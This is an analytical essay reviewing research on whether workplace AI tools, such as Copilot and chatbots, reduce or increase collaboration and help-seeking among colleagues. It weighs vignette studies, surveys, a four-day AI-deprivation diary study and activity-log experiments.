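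Atlassian sells software for teamwork, so it has an interest in finding that teams need help staying connected. The survey also can't separate the effect of AI from the traits of its heavy users, since ambition may lead an employee both to take on other people's work and to try new tools. Its ranking of activities doesn't show how many hours people spent on each. The survey still suggests that the behaviour Ranganathan and Ye saw at one company also occurs elsewhere.

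Ranganathan and Ye also noticed people sending AI prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Ye told Counts that this removed some of the natural stopping points in the working day. Colleagues often talk at those points, although Ye didn't say whether the people sending prompts would otherwise have talked to anyone. If so, AI displaced a conversation unrelated to the task they gave it. Ranganathan and Ye recommend protecting time for check-ins and conversation so that work doesn't become entirely solitary.

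### How AI can add contact, or make it better

At the technology company, some of the work that people took over from colleagues came back to those colleagues. Engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting code that other employees had produced with AI, and those employees informally asked them to finish half-completed changes. Engineers also coached people who were "vibe-coding", which means describing what a program should do and letting AI write the code. A product manager who would once have asked an engineer to build something now asked the engineer to repair it, so the two dealt with each other at the end of the task instead of the beginning.

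The number of exchanges may well have risen, but they weren't all alike. Through coaching, a product manager can learn how the engineers' system works, and the engineers learn what the product manager is trying to build. The product manager learns much less when an engineer just repairs their code. Researchers use "workslop" to mean AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient has to correct or redo, and Chow and colleagues cite research that links it with frustration and lower trust. An engineer who receives a lot of it might get to know a colleague better but like working with them less.

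Checking doesn't always involve a second person. At MFS and Bristol Myers Squibb, the person who asked for the draft also reviewed it. AI output adds contact between colleagues mainly when its user can't judge it, as with product managers who don't know how to program. The engineers at the technology company seem to have done a great deal of this checking for others.

Workers can also spend the time that AI saves with colleagues. Someone who finishes a summary in half an hour instead of two hours could have lunch with the team, and using AI may make her want to. Chow and colleagues cite research by Tang and others in which frequent use of AI at work was associated with loneliness, but also made people want more contact and led them to help colleagues more. This is somewhat encouraging, since helping a colleague is an exchange. But the same people were more likely to sleep badly and drink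 more, which suggests that the extra helping may not have made up for what they had lost. Workers may also fill the saved time with tasks of their own, as many did at the technology company.

AI can also ease the overload on people whom everyone asks for help. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, cites research on software developers who used Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They wrote more accurate code, so they needed less help from others to review it and resolve problems. This helped the top contributors, who maintain projects and often spend a lot of time resolving such problems, avoid overwhelm and burnout.

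This relief may also benefit the people who still need the top contributors' help. If a maintainer gets 30 questions a week and AI answers 20 of them, she can spend three times as long on each of the other ten without working more. She would have fewer but more useful conversations, which is roughly what companies hope for when they send routine personnel questions to AI and difficult ones to a person.

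This works only if someone can sort the questions correctly, and the asker usually does the sorting. Zhao warns that mentors may be glad to lose simple questions but feel undervalued if they stop getting complex ones too. An asker can probably tell a simple question from a complex one. She will find it much harder to recognise a simple question that would have led to an important answer, because she doesn't know about the problem a colleague would have pointed out.

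Some people who help their colleagues also miss being asked. At the AI company Anthropic, engineers now often ask its model Claude before they ask colleagues. One engineer there, who liked working with people, found it sad to "need" them less.

### Why the asker's choice can be wrong for the team

In an invented example, someone on a team needs a routine fact for a report. Asking a colleague takes ten minutes of her time and ten of his. Asking an AI tool takes her four minutes, and the answer is just as good. She chooses AI, which saves her six minutes and the team 16.

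Now suppose that when she asks her colleague, he occasionally notices something that matters to a third member of the team. Perhaps that person is about to build a budget on the same outdated figure, and his remark saves them five hours of rework. If this happens in one exchange in 20, asking him saves the team an average of 15 minutes. Asking takes 16 minutes more of the team's time than using AI, so AI still saves one minute overall. If it happens in one exchange in ten, asking saves an average of 30 minutes, and the team loses an average of 14 minutes each time she uses AI instead. The two options are equal at a rate of about one in 19.

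She makes the same choice at all of these rates because she compares ten minutes of her own time with four, and the five hours come out of someone else's time. If the mistakes took up her own time and she knew that one question in ten would prevent one, she would ask, since ten minutes of talking would save her 30 on average.

She might choose AI when it harms the team even if she cares about her colleagues. Like the engineers in the water department, she wouldn't know that a warning was missing, and a manager would see only that the report was finished six minutes sooner.

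The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the AI tool could read the team's documents and caught half of the mistakes that the colleague would have caught, then even at one in ten she would lose only 15 minutes by using it, and AI would be ahead by a minute. AI would also be ahead by a minute if each question took the colleague another 15 minutes to get back into his own work, because asking would then take 31 more minutes of working time than using AI. Adding some value for trust between them would push the result back towards asking. A company could estimate the minutes fairly easily, but it would have more trouble estimating how often routine questions lead to useful warnings.

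The asker also leaves the colleague's ten minutes out of her calculation, which can make her use AI too little. Suppose he sits at the next desk and always knows where to look, so asking him takes only two minutes of her time. It still takes ten of his, because he has to find the answer. AI takes her four minutes as before, so now she asks him. Each question takes 12 minutes of the team's time instead of four, and the team would be better off if she used AI unless at least one question in about 38 prevents a five-hour mistake. Colleagues who are quick, friendly and nearby will get the most such questions.

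## Do people who use AI ask their colleagues for help less often?

The most direct test so far is the vignette study by Chow and colleagues. Participants imagined working for an invented company and preparing one section of a presentation while a colleague, called Sam in some versions, prepared another. The colleague was a peer who knew the team's work about as well as they did.

Their section called for one of four tasks. In the reassurance task, the worker was summarising the lessons of a finished project and began to doubt her view of what had happened. In the brainstorming task, she had to propose ideas for new products. In the proofreading task, she wanted to improve a draft about industry trends. In the search task, she had to find out what competitors had recently launched.

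In four of the 36 scenarios, one for each task, the worker did the job by herself without AI. In the other 32 she used an AI tool. Nearly all participants judged eight scenarios with AI and two without. The researchers discarded 16 answers that took less than ten seconds, leaving 2,444 judgements.

The study therefore compared working with AI to working alone. The worker had not already consulted Sam in any scenario. Participants rated whether they would bring Sam in after working on the task, so the study measured whether people want a second opinion less after using AI than after working alone. The help-seeking score was the average of three ratings, from 1 to 5, of whether they would value Sam's feedback, seek it and use it. Only one of these is about asking, though participants who gave a higher rating on one tended to give higher ratings on the others.

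AI lowered the score by 0.24 points on average, about the same as if one participant in four had answered one point lower. The drop was about a third of the 0.73 points by which a participant's answers typically varied between scenarios in a pilot. Participants' comfort with involving Sam, scored separately, fell by about the same amount.

| Task | Help-seeking without AI | Help-seeking with AI | Fall |
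|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 4.05 | 3.89 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Brainstorming | 4.00 | 3.59 | 0.41 |
| Proofreading | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.26 |
| Search | 3.68 | 3.56 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Participants' wish to consult Sam fell most for brainstorming when they used AI. Without AI, they were almost as keen to consult Sam about ideas as about their own doubts. With AI, they were hardly keener than when they looked up competitors' products, the task for which they wanted Sam least. Chow and colleagues report some of the averages behind these comparisons, and the rest are calculated from the figures they report. One participant considered AI "much more reliable and better sourced than my coworkers". The researchers also suggest that a polished list can look finished when it isn't, because it is hard to judge whether a set of ideas is good enough.

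A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, so AI may have had an effect even where the result isn't significant. The researchers compared many pairs of conditions, which makes chance findings more likely, so they set a stricter standard. The fall in help-seeking for reassurance is significant by the usual standard but not by the stricter one. Judging from the spread of the answers, the true fall for search could be anything from roughly zero to a quarter of a point. The study is good evidence that AI reduced help-seeking more for brainstorming than for search, but it can't rule out that search and proofreading fell by similar amounts.

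The order of the scenarios may have made the effect of AI look slightly too large. The first scenario, a warm-up, never involved AI, and the second always did. Scores drifted down very slightly over the ten scenarios, and the researchers adjusted for a steady drift. But if people were unusually generous in their first answer, that adjustment wouldn't remove all of the advantage this gave to working without AI.

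### Dull tasks in the vignette study

Participants' inclination to consult Sam changed least for search, the most routine of the four tasks. This could suggest that handing dull tasks to AI does little harm to contact between colleagues. But participants were already least inclined to consult Sam about search. Some said they didn't want to bother a colleague with a question they could answer themselves, and one said that talking to coworkers wouldn't change the outcome much. The low starting point can't be the whole explanation, though, because a score of 3.68 out of 5 had plenty of room to fall.

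What the worker would do without AI matters more. In the study's comparison version, the worker searched company websites and other public sources, so AI replaced a web search. Search engines had presumably already replaced asking colleagues for most questions of this kind. A store assistant who asks a manager about stock, or a broker who asks the technical team for market figures, needs information available only inside the organisation. AI could displace far more exchanges of that kind, but the study didn't include such a task.

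The researchers varied whether the AI tool had access to the company's own information. Participants who imagined using the company's tool were no less inclined to seek Sam's help than those who imagined using a general chatbot. In a further analysis, those with the company tool were less comfortable involving Sam in search and more comfortable involving Sam in proofreading. The researchers treat these as possible trends, because they hadn't planned the analysis and the differences were small.

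Help-seeking for proofreading fell clearly, but some participants may not have seen that task as a chore. The worker in the scenario wanted to know whether her draft was clear, well organised and complete, and many people would value a colleague's opinion on that. Some participants may have regarded thinking up product ideas as a chore, since the presentation was due the same day. Chow and colleagues didn't ask how much participants valued each task, so their results can't show whether AI reduces help-seeking more for tasks that people consider unimportant.

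There was also no significant difference in people's willingness to ask a colleague between using AI for suggestions and having it do the whole job. In the proofreading scenarios, for example, the tool either gave feedback on the draft or rewrote it. A worker who gives AI only a minor part may therefore be just as likely to leave her colleague out, probably because in both cases she feels she has had the help she needed. People were less inclined to ask when they used AI privately than when colleagues could see the conversation.

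The researchers conclude that the relationships of junior staff are more vulnerable than those of managers, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the scenarios with AI, junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers on help-seeking. Only 21 participants were managers, and the comparison left out the scenarios without AI, so junior staff may be less inclined to consult Sam whether or not they use AI.

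Chow and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of service employees in China, by Yu, Zhang and Wang, that is consistent with their main result. Employees who worked with AI more sought less help from colleagues, which Yu, Zhang and Wang attributed to employees feeling that they had the resources to do the job. This fits written comments from participants in the vignette study, one of whom would still have valued a colleague's help but would "need it less". These people seem to be asking less because they consider the problem solved, which a manager could easily mistake for reluctance to ask.

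### Turning to AI before a teammate

For what people already do at work, the evidence comes mainly from surveys. In October 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published one by BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Kate Niederhoffer, Kristina Rapuano and their co-authors had surveyed just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers in more than 20 industries. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), an unsigned blog post, gives the main percentages:

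| Statement | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| AI takes the place of a teammate when I need quick information | 83% |
| AI takes the place of a teammate for a routine conversation or check-in | 37% |
| I habitually go to AI rather than to my colleagues | 20% |
| Teammates come to me less often because they go to AI first | 49% |

The 83% is less dramatic than it looks because it doesn't measure how often people use AI instead of asking a colleague. Someone could agree after using AI twice to find a fact she would otherwise have asked a teammate for. The 37% is more worrying, because the point of a check-in is mostly to talk to the other person.

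The last two rows are compatible, because a fairly small group of heavy AI users could leave many people with fewer questions to answer. Suppose someone usually gets questions from three colleagues, and each has a 20% chance of being among the fifth of workers who habitually go to AI first. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The exact match with the half of workers who receive fewer questions is a coincidence, but the example shows how both figures could be true.

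People can be wrong about why they are asked less, however, because they notice the drop in questions but seldom see its cause. A project may have ended, or new recruits may have learned the job. SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company, from another *Harvard Business Review* article, as saying "No one really asks me anything anymore." He believed that his staff asked Copilot instead. He may well be right, but he inferred this from the lack of questions.

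The survey's most quoted result concerns trust. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that trust and coordination drop by at least 20% when people ask AI instead of a colleague. The survey found that people who turned to AI more often trusted their teammates less and had more trouble coordinating with them. It collected answers at one point in time, so it did not measure a drop. Its write-up said more cautiously that trust and coordination "seemed to erode".

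AI use could weaken trust between colleagues, or weak trust could lead them to use AI. People who stop asking each other for help lose chances to build trust, but someone who doesn't trust a teammate to answer honestly, or to keep the request private, has good reason to ask a chatbot instead. Something else could also cause both. A team that has just lost its manager and works from four cities would probably report weak trust and poor coordination, and its members would probably ask AI many questions, even if AI had caused none of those problems.

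In the same survey, 71% of daily AI users rated their team as highly specialised, compared with 56% of infrequent users. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers regarded this as a false impression that comes from working beside a tool that seems to know everything. They may be right, but the same difficulty applies here, because specialised teams may have more use for AI.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest, because it sells coaching to employers and a survey showing that AI weakens teams helps it do so. In an infographic about an earlier survey with Stanford, on workslop, BetterUp presents its own platform as the way to turn spending on AI into better performance. BetterUp's *The Case for Conditions* reports that people who use AI more perform better only in companies with a strong "coaching culture". The survey could still be right, and Stanford researchers took part in the work,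 but it would be reassuring to see a researcher with no such interest find the same.

*Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less*, a blog post, cites a similar finding from a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Half of the employees said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. Like the 83%, this figure shows how many people have ever used AI this way, but gives little indication of how much contact they have lost.

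Workers' reasons for choosing AI over a colleague are often practical. SmarterArticles cites Microsoft's 2025 survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, in which 42% mentioned AI's round-the-clock availability, 30% its speed and quality, and 28% its ability to supply ideas on demand. Fear of looking incompetent may also matter, but someone who needs a figure at nine in the evening may have nobody to ask. In that case, using AI either displaces no question to a colleague or replaces one she would have asked the next morning.

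### Most frequent users report no change

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey published in November that seems to contradict all this. People who used AI at work at least a few times a week said they had spent less time searching and writing since they began using it, but most reported no change in collaboration.

Gallup also sells workplace advice and coaching, but a finding of no change doesn't help it sell them, so the result is a useful check on BetterUp's. "Most" could still leave a large minority whose collaboration changed, and some of them may be collaborating more.

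Both surveys could be right, because they asked different things. Suppose a worker used to ask colleagues four quick questions a week, each taking two minutes, and now asks AI instead. She can truthfully say that AI takes the place of a teammate when she needs quick information. But she has lost only eight minutes of contact in a 40-hour week, about a third of one percent of her time, so she will probably say no if a pollster asks whether she collaborates less. Those eight minutes could still be a large loss of contact if they were the only times she spoke to those colleagues.

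Gains and losses in collaboration could also cancel out. Some engineers in Ranganathan and Ye's study had to repair colleagues' AI-written code. An engineer in that position might ask fewer questions but spend more time on other people's code, and report that the amount of collaboration hasn't changed.

The drop in searching is also relevant, because if AI mainly replaces work people did with a search engine, it should leave most contact between colleagues unchanged, as it seems to have done for the search task in the vignette study. The drop in writing is harder to interpret, because people write some things alone and others with colleagues' help.

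Gallup asked frequent users about a change since they began using AI, which is more informative than comparing them with non-users. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report, finds that AI users are more likely to hold good-quality jobs already. Such jobs may well come with friendlier colleagues and more time to talk to them. If so, comparing users with non-users could make AI look harmless, or even good for teams, even if it was reducing users' contact with colleagues.

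### Four days without AI

Researchers can also test whether AI has displaced questions to colleagues by taking it away and seeing whether the questions return. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to do without language models for four consecutive working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, at least five times a day, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Ten people completed the study and wrote 200 entries.

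Without AI, participants went back to asking other people some of their questions, and two of them found their help better than what they got from a language model. One graduate student thought people would discuss things more if the experiment lasted a year.

But participants assumed that others would find their questions tiring. One avoided asking for fear of being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that a quick search would answer. A content creator said that when she wanted another point of view, she usually switched chatbots, such as from ChatGPT to Grok, rather than asking a person.

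When participants went without AI, they asked nobody for help with much of the work they would have given it. One put tasks off until the study was over, and another gave up on organising information. They also used Google, which now felt laborious, and accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. A colleague could have corrected the email or helped to find the information, but no colleague was asked. This suggests that counting each task people give to AI as a lost exchange would greatly overstate how many exchanges it displaces.

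The study can't show what these people would have done if they had never used AI. They had grown used to instant answers, and some may have lost the habit of asking colleagues or lost touch with people they used to ask. Four days without AI is probably too short to restore the habit or the contacts. If such losses are common, taking AI away would bring back fewer exchanges than its arrival removed, and the experiment would understate how much AI displaces collaboration.

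Oh and colleagues also studied only ten people, whom they chose because they relied heavily on language models. Six were university students, one was a DJ and one taught English privately. Several of them can't have had many workplace colleagues, so their reluctance to ask for help may apply more to friends, professors and fellow students than to coworkers in an office.

However, their social surroundings resembled those of many workplaces. They described AI use as normal and expected, and one said that even a professor told students to use it for paperwork. That expectation may have made them hesitate to ask others for help even while they had no AI.

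### Loneliness and helping

AI could also change how much help people give their colleagues. *No Person Is an Island*, the main study on this, by Tang, Koopman and colleagues, linked frequent AI use at work both to loneliness and to helping colleagues more.

The paper appeared in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT launched. Research takes longer than that to carry out and publish, so it must largely concern earlier kinds of AI, which did particular jobs and few of which could hold a conversation. A chatbot might make its users less lonely, because it answers pleasantly at any hour, or lonelier, because it can replace more of the people they used to talk to. We can't tell which from Tang and colleagues' findings.

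They do suggest an effect that the vignette study would miss. If working with AI gradually makes people want company, the effect would build up over weeks, so it wouldn't appear in a participant who spends 37 seconds on a scenario. Someone who has worked with AI for a month may go to a colleague for reasons unrelated to the task, and may offer help as well as ask for it.

However, giving more help doesn't fully make up for asking for less. Most help at work probably begins with a request, so if everyone on a team takes their questions to AI, people who want to help will have fewer chances to. They would have to offer unprompted, and offering unwanted help can be as awkward as asking for help. Giving more help best makes up for asking less on a team where some people use AI heavily and others still ask their colleagues.

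Chow and colleagues mention other research in which loneliness encouraged people to seek help in workplaces whose culture gave their work a strong sense of meaning. Loneliness may therefore bring one team closer and leave another unchanged. An average over both teams would show little change in how often people asked for or gave help, even though AI had affected relationships in each.

### Intentions, memories and actual questions

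None of these studies counted the questions that people asked each other. Chow and colleagues defend measuring intentions by citing earlier research in which responses to vignettes came reasonably close to real decisions. That research is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A fall of 0.24 points on a scale can't be converted into a number of conversations, because two people who both move from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" about seeking Sam's feedback might then act quite differently.

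A real Sam may also be busy. That would shrink the effect of AI if it stopped people from asking him whether or not they had AI, and enlarge the effect if it sent more of them to the chatbot. Finding out would require watching people work on a real task with a real colleague available, and the researchers propose studying actual help-seeking in simulated workplaces.

Surveys cover real colleagues, but they rely on memory, and the wording of a question can affect what people remember. People asked whether AI takes the place of a teammate think of times when it did, while people asked whether collaboration has changed think of meetings and joint projects. These take up most of the time that colleagues spend together, and AI may hardly have affected them.

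People are least likely to remember their smallest exchanges with colleagues, which are also the ones a chatbot can most easily replace. Someone who used to ask five quick questions a week and now asks four has cut her questions by a fifth, but she would probably report, sincerely, that nothing had changed. A team of ten people like her would have ten fewer conversations a week.

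## Does collaboration fall in records of email, meetings and shared work?

Four large studies have followed Copilot users through activity logs, such as records of time spent on email and in meetings. Microsoft uses the name Copilot for both an assistant in its office programs and a coding tool on GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns. Office workers with the assistant communicated about as much as before, or more, while open-source programmers with the coding tool worked more by themselves.

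### Less time on email, as many replies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* is the only one of the four studies that assigned the tool at random. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers who used Microsoft's office programs heavily, mostly early- and mid-career staff such as analysts and project managers. Half of them got Copilot for six months. The researchers compared changes in their habits with changes among the other participants at the same firm, so a busy season would have affected both groups alike.

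Workers with access to Copilot could choose whether to use it. They used it in 41% of weeks on average, and one in ten never did. The researchers therefore estimated one set of effects for everyone with access and another for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Per week | Before | Change, everyone with access | Change, regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
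| Emails read | 157.5 | −7.3 | −21.4 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Hours in scheduled Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Documents finished with co-authors | 0.14 | +0.01 | +0.03 |

The figures for regular users rest on the assumption that occasional users saved no time. Every 100 workers with access together saved about 129 hours a week on email. Dividing that total among the roughly 36 who became regular users because they had access gives 3.6 hours each. If occasional users also saved time, regular users saved less than that.

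A 2026 update of the paper counts users more broadly. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary on a trade site, reports that 80% of workers with access used the tool in the second half of the trial. These users spent about two fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 17%. The average cut for everyone with access was 1.4 hours, or 12%, almost the same as in the earlier version. This average is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on which workers chose to use the tool. The update also found no clear change in how many tasks people did or in the kinds of work they took on.

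The number of email conversations that people replied to hardly changed, and the estimate makes an average fall of more than about 2.5% unlikely. They also replied about as quickly as before, so most of the time saved seems to have come from faster reading and writing.

But the researchers counted replies to emails that a worker had received, and a question to a colleague usually starts with an email that the worker sends. Someone who stopped sending such questions could still reply to as many conversations as before. Her colleagues would have fewer emails to reply to, but most of them weren't in the study. She would also receive fewer answers, and regular users did read about 14% fewer emails. The researchers find this unsurprising if Copilot was summarising emails. Summarising probably explains most of the drop, but asking fewer questions would also reduce the number of emails read, and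 the researchers couldn't see what any email was about.

The evidence on meetings is firmer. Workers with access to the new tool spent about five minutes more a week in scheduled Teams meetings. That difference could be due to chance, but an average fall of more than a minute is very unlikely. They also attended about 2% more meetings, but the increase in large meetings came almost entirely in the first month, and the researchers suspect that the extra ones were training sessions for the tool.

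The researchers suggest that email changed and meetings didn't because a worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, whereas shortening a meeting takes the agreement of the people in it. They also considered whether AI saved time in meetings and people used that time to do more in them. In that case they would have expected a shift in the kinds of meetings people attended, but they found little sign of one.

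Most participants had few close coworkers with Copilot with whom they could agree on new habits. The researchers identified each person's closest coworkers from joint meetings, calls, emails, chats and documents, and the median participant had just one who also had Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, noted that the effect on meetings might be different if more colleagues had it. The later paper found no significant differences between participants with more and fewer such coworkers. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about teams in which everyone has it.

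The only sign of a change in joint work was in documents with several contributors, which regular users finished in about nine days instead of twelve. They also completed more of these documents, but only one extra every nine months. Faster completion could mean that co-authors kept up with each other's edits more easily, or that they discussed the text less.

Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as stretches of at least 30 minutes in the working day without opening Outlook. Someone could spend such a stretch in a meeting or at a colleague's desk, so the gain was not necessarily time spent working alone.

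Microsoft, which sells Copilot, employed three of the four researchers, and its marketing team recruited the firms. The researchers still reported several results that don't help sell Copilot, such as finding no change in meetings. Random assignment also left them less room to choose a flattering comparison.

### When more colleagues have the tool

The business school INSEAD ran a smaller experiment with 316 employees of a European technology services firm. It is reported in *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, another version of the working paper mentioned at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the employees' 42 teams either to use an AI assistant customised with the firm's own knowledge or to work as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks,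 meaning they were better connected to their colleagues.

This is surprising, because companies in the MIT study hoped that an assistant that knows the organisation would make it unnecessary to consult experts. The INSEAD researchers suggest that the tool makes its users more useful as sources of knowledge and also works as a translator, which makes it easier to collaborate with people in other roles. Technical support specialists gained more than sales staff as sources of knowledge, while sales staff gained most in the number of projects they carried out. If the researchers are right, colleagues may stop asking a specialist for routine facts and start asking her for things that only she can work out with the tool's help.

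People can become more central without any rise in total contact. If people in the comparison teams started taking their questions to colleagues with the assistant, those colleagues would become more central while people in the comparison teams had less contact with one another. The other version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, describes the result as a rise in density, which is the share of all possible links between people that exist. Shifting contact from one colleague to another wouldn't raise density, so this is better evidence of growth, though it comes from a single firm over three months.

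*The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks Among Knowledge Workers* (October 2026) is a study of more than 12,000 workers during a staggered rollout of Copilot. Those with Copilot spent more time collaborating and had more contacts, but they relied more on ties that were already strong.

A worker can gain contacts while spending a larger share of her collaboration time with her closest colleagues. For example, she might spend ten hours a week with colleagues before using Copilot, six with her three closest and four with ten others. With Copilot, she might spend twelve hours, eight with the same three and four with fourteen others. Her average time with each of the more distant colleagues would fall from 24 minutes a week to about 17.

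This could matter for the side benefits of contact. The engineer noticed that the pipe work clashed with a bridge repair because she was working on something else, and close colleagues are more likely to know the same things already. On the other hand, a worker who knows fourteen people slightly has more people to ask for help than one who knows ten. Chow and colleagues cite research in which star performers stood out for the networks of colleagues they had built, rather than for greater cognitive ability. Those networks gave them ideas, help and expertise, but it is hard to say how much time with each person is needed to maintain one.

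Studies of staggered rollouts can also go wrong once most of a company has the tool, because researchers may end up comparing new users with people who already have it. If AI is still increasing contact among the earlier users, the new users will seem to fall behind, and a study that finds a rise in collaboration will understate it. The 66-firm experiment avoided this because every firm kept a comparison group without Copilot. A more serious worry with any staggered rollout is that the first licences may go to people whose contact with colleagues was about to grow anyway.

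### Open-source developers work more alone

The clearest fall in collaboration is among developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. Many of these developers are volunteers. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Frank Nagle of MIT and researchers from GitHub, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the University of California, Irvine, studied more than 187,000 developers between 2022 and 2024.

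GitHub made Copilot free for developers who maintained popular open-source projects, while other developers normally had to pay. Eligibility therefore depended on a project's popularity, not on how its maintainer felt about AI. A maintainer whose project only just qualifies is probably much like one whose project only just misses out, so if their work habits diverge after the free offer begins, the offer is the most likely reason. Simply comparing people who bought Copilot with people who didn't would be less reliable, because the buyers may already have been more inclined to work alone.

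Such a comparison is less informative about projects far from the cut-off. Some eligible developers will also have ignored the offer, and some ineligible ones will have paid for Copilot. Both would make the difference between the groups smaller than the effect of using Copilot.

*Beyond Productivity*, LaMontagne's MIT summary of the research, reports that developers with free access to generative AI increased the share of their tasks spent on core work, such as writing code and fixing bugs, by 12%. The share spent on managerial work fell by 25%. Managerial tasks included discussing bug fixes with other developers and reviewing their requests for changes, so many of them involved interacting with colleagues. Developers also did more of their work independently.

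Copilot could reduce these exchanges without taking over any managerial work. Nagle's explanation is that people code more when coding takes less effort. Developers on these projects are often overburdened and spend less time coding than they would like. When a tool speeds up their coding, they give up more of it for each hour they spend on someone else's request, so they may let a discussion go unanswered even though AI did nothing to answer it. Contact would then fall because AI helped with the work they valued and they cut back on work they valued less, rather than because they took their questions to a chatbot.

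LaMontagne interprets the data as a sign that developers took problems to Copilot that they would once have taken to their peers. That is plausible, but GitHub doesn't record the questions developers stop asking each other. Developers with Copilot also spent more time starting new projects and trying new programming languages. New projects usually have one contributor, so a developer who starts one will do more work alone even if they haven't stopped working with anyone. Nagle is still worried, and calls "this reduction in collaboration" something that society will have to manage.

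Another study of GitHub Copilot seems to contradict this one. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) looked at projects rather than individuals and measured participation by the number of developers who contributed code to each project. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and skill, cites it as finding that Copilot increased both participation and the amount of code contributed.

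Both results could be true. Suppose ten developers on a project each write six comments a month to the others, for a total of 60. If Copilot helps two more people join and everyone now writes five, the total is still 60, but the original ten each write less than before.

### Time, counts and shares

The studies also measure different things. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (August 2026), a Microsoft Research study, counted what people did in Microsoft's programs. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* reports results for heavy users, who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks. Their actions in productivity programs rose by 21.2% and their communication actions by 7.1%.

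The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. This removes lasting differences between people, such as a habit of sending many messages, but not differences that arise during the study. For example, an employee who takes on a big project in the third week may use Copilot, write more documents and message more people, all because of the project. Collab365 Spaces therefore treats the figures as associations, not as gains every user can expect.

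Communication grew less than document work, so it became a smaller share of what heavy users did. A worker who took 100 actions of each kind before would now take about 121 in productivity programs and 107 in communication. Communication would fall from 50% to 47% of her actions, although she would communicate more than before.

The open-source result could instead overstate the drop in managerial work, because it measures managerial tasks as a share of all tasks. If 20 of a developer's 100 monthly tasks were managerial, a 25% drop in their share would bring it down to 15%. But if Copilot also raised the developer's total to 133 tasks a month, about 20 of them would still be managerial. An increase of a third in total activity seems unlikely, so the number of managerial tasks probably did fall, but by less than a quarter if developers did more work altogether.

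Time, counts and shares can all move differently for the same worker, as in this invented week:

| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to colleagues | 20 | 22 | +10% |
| Minutes spent on those messages | 100 | 88 | −12% |
| Messages as a share of all logged actions | 25% (20 of 80) | 22% (22 of 100) | −12% |

Communication would appear to rise if measured by the number of messages, but to fall if measured in minutes or shares. The experiment at 66 firms mainly measured time, though it also counted replies. The Microsoft Research study used counts, and the main results for open-source developers are shares. Counts are the most relevant measure of displacement, but minutes matter too, because ten brief messages may do less for a relationship than one long conversation.

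The setting probably explains some of the remaining difference. Office workers have managers, regular meetings and colleagues whose approval they need, and they can't drop much of that on their own. An open-source maintainer can stop replying to a discussion and go back to coding. Office workers have similar freedom only in small things, such as whether to walk over to someone's desk with a question. If AI affects office contact as it did open-source work, the loss is most likely in these unscheduled conversations, which the researchers didn't measure.

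The number of people with the tool also matters. A lone user still gets emails and meeting invitations from colleagues who work as before, which maintains much of her contact with them. Once the whole team has AI, everyone can start asking fewer questions at the same time. But the results from INSEAD and the staggered rollout suggest that contact can rise when more people have the tool. They weaken the idea that the 66-firm experiment missed a fall only because few colleagues had Copilot.

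### What a log leaves out

The meeting figures from the 66 firms cover scheduled Teams meetings but not spontaneous calls, and the researchers left out ten firms that mainly used other software for video meetings. They used chat messages to identify people's close coworkers but didn't report whether people with Copilot sent fewer messages. Colleagues ask many quick questions in calls, in chats or in person, and Microsoft's software doesn't log in-person conversations.

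Total email time can also hide a small loss of collaboration. People with access saved an estimated 77 minutes of email time a week, with a margin of error of about 22 minutes either way. If ten of those minutes came from quick questions they no longer emailed to colleagues, that loss would be well inside the margin and would look like time saved. A bigger study would narrow the margin but still couldn't distinguish a question that nobody sent from an email that someone read faster.

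What colleagues do together can also change while the amount of contact stays the same. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) followed software teams that plan their work in short cycles, before and after they adopted AI. The number of lines of code that developers submitted didn't change significantly, but the teams completed 59.1% more work, measured in story points, which are the teams' estimates of a task's size. In observations and feedback sessions, the researchers learned that developers spent less time writing code together and more time reviewing and combining it. They concluded that AI had changed how the teams collaborated without reducing collaboration.

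A log of the hours that two developers spend together might be identical before and after such a change, so you would have to ask the developers whether the conversation is as good. Two people who write code together discuss the problem while they are still solving it, whereas a reviewer often sees only the solution. The researchers think the change may preserve the team's cohesion, but they based that on impressions and didn't measure it.

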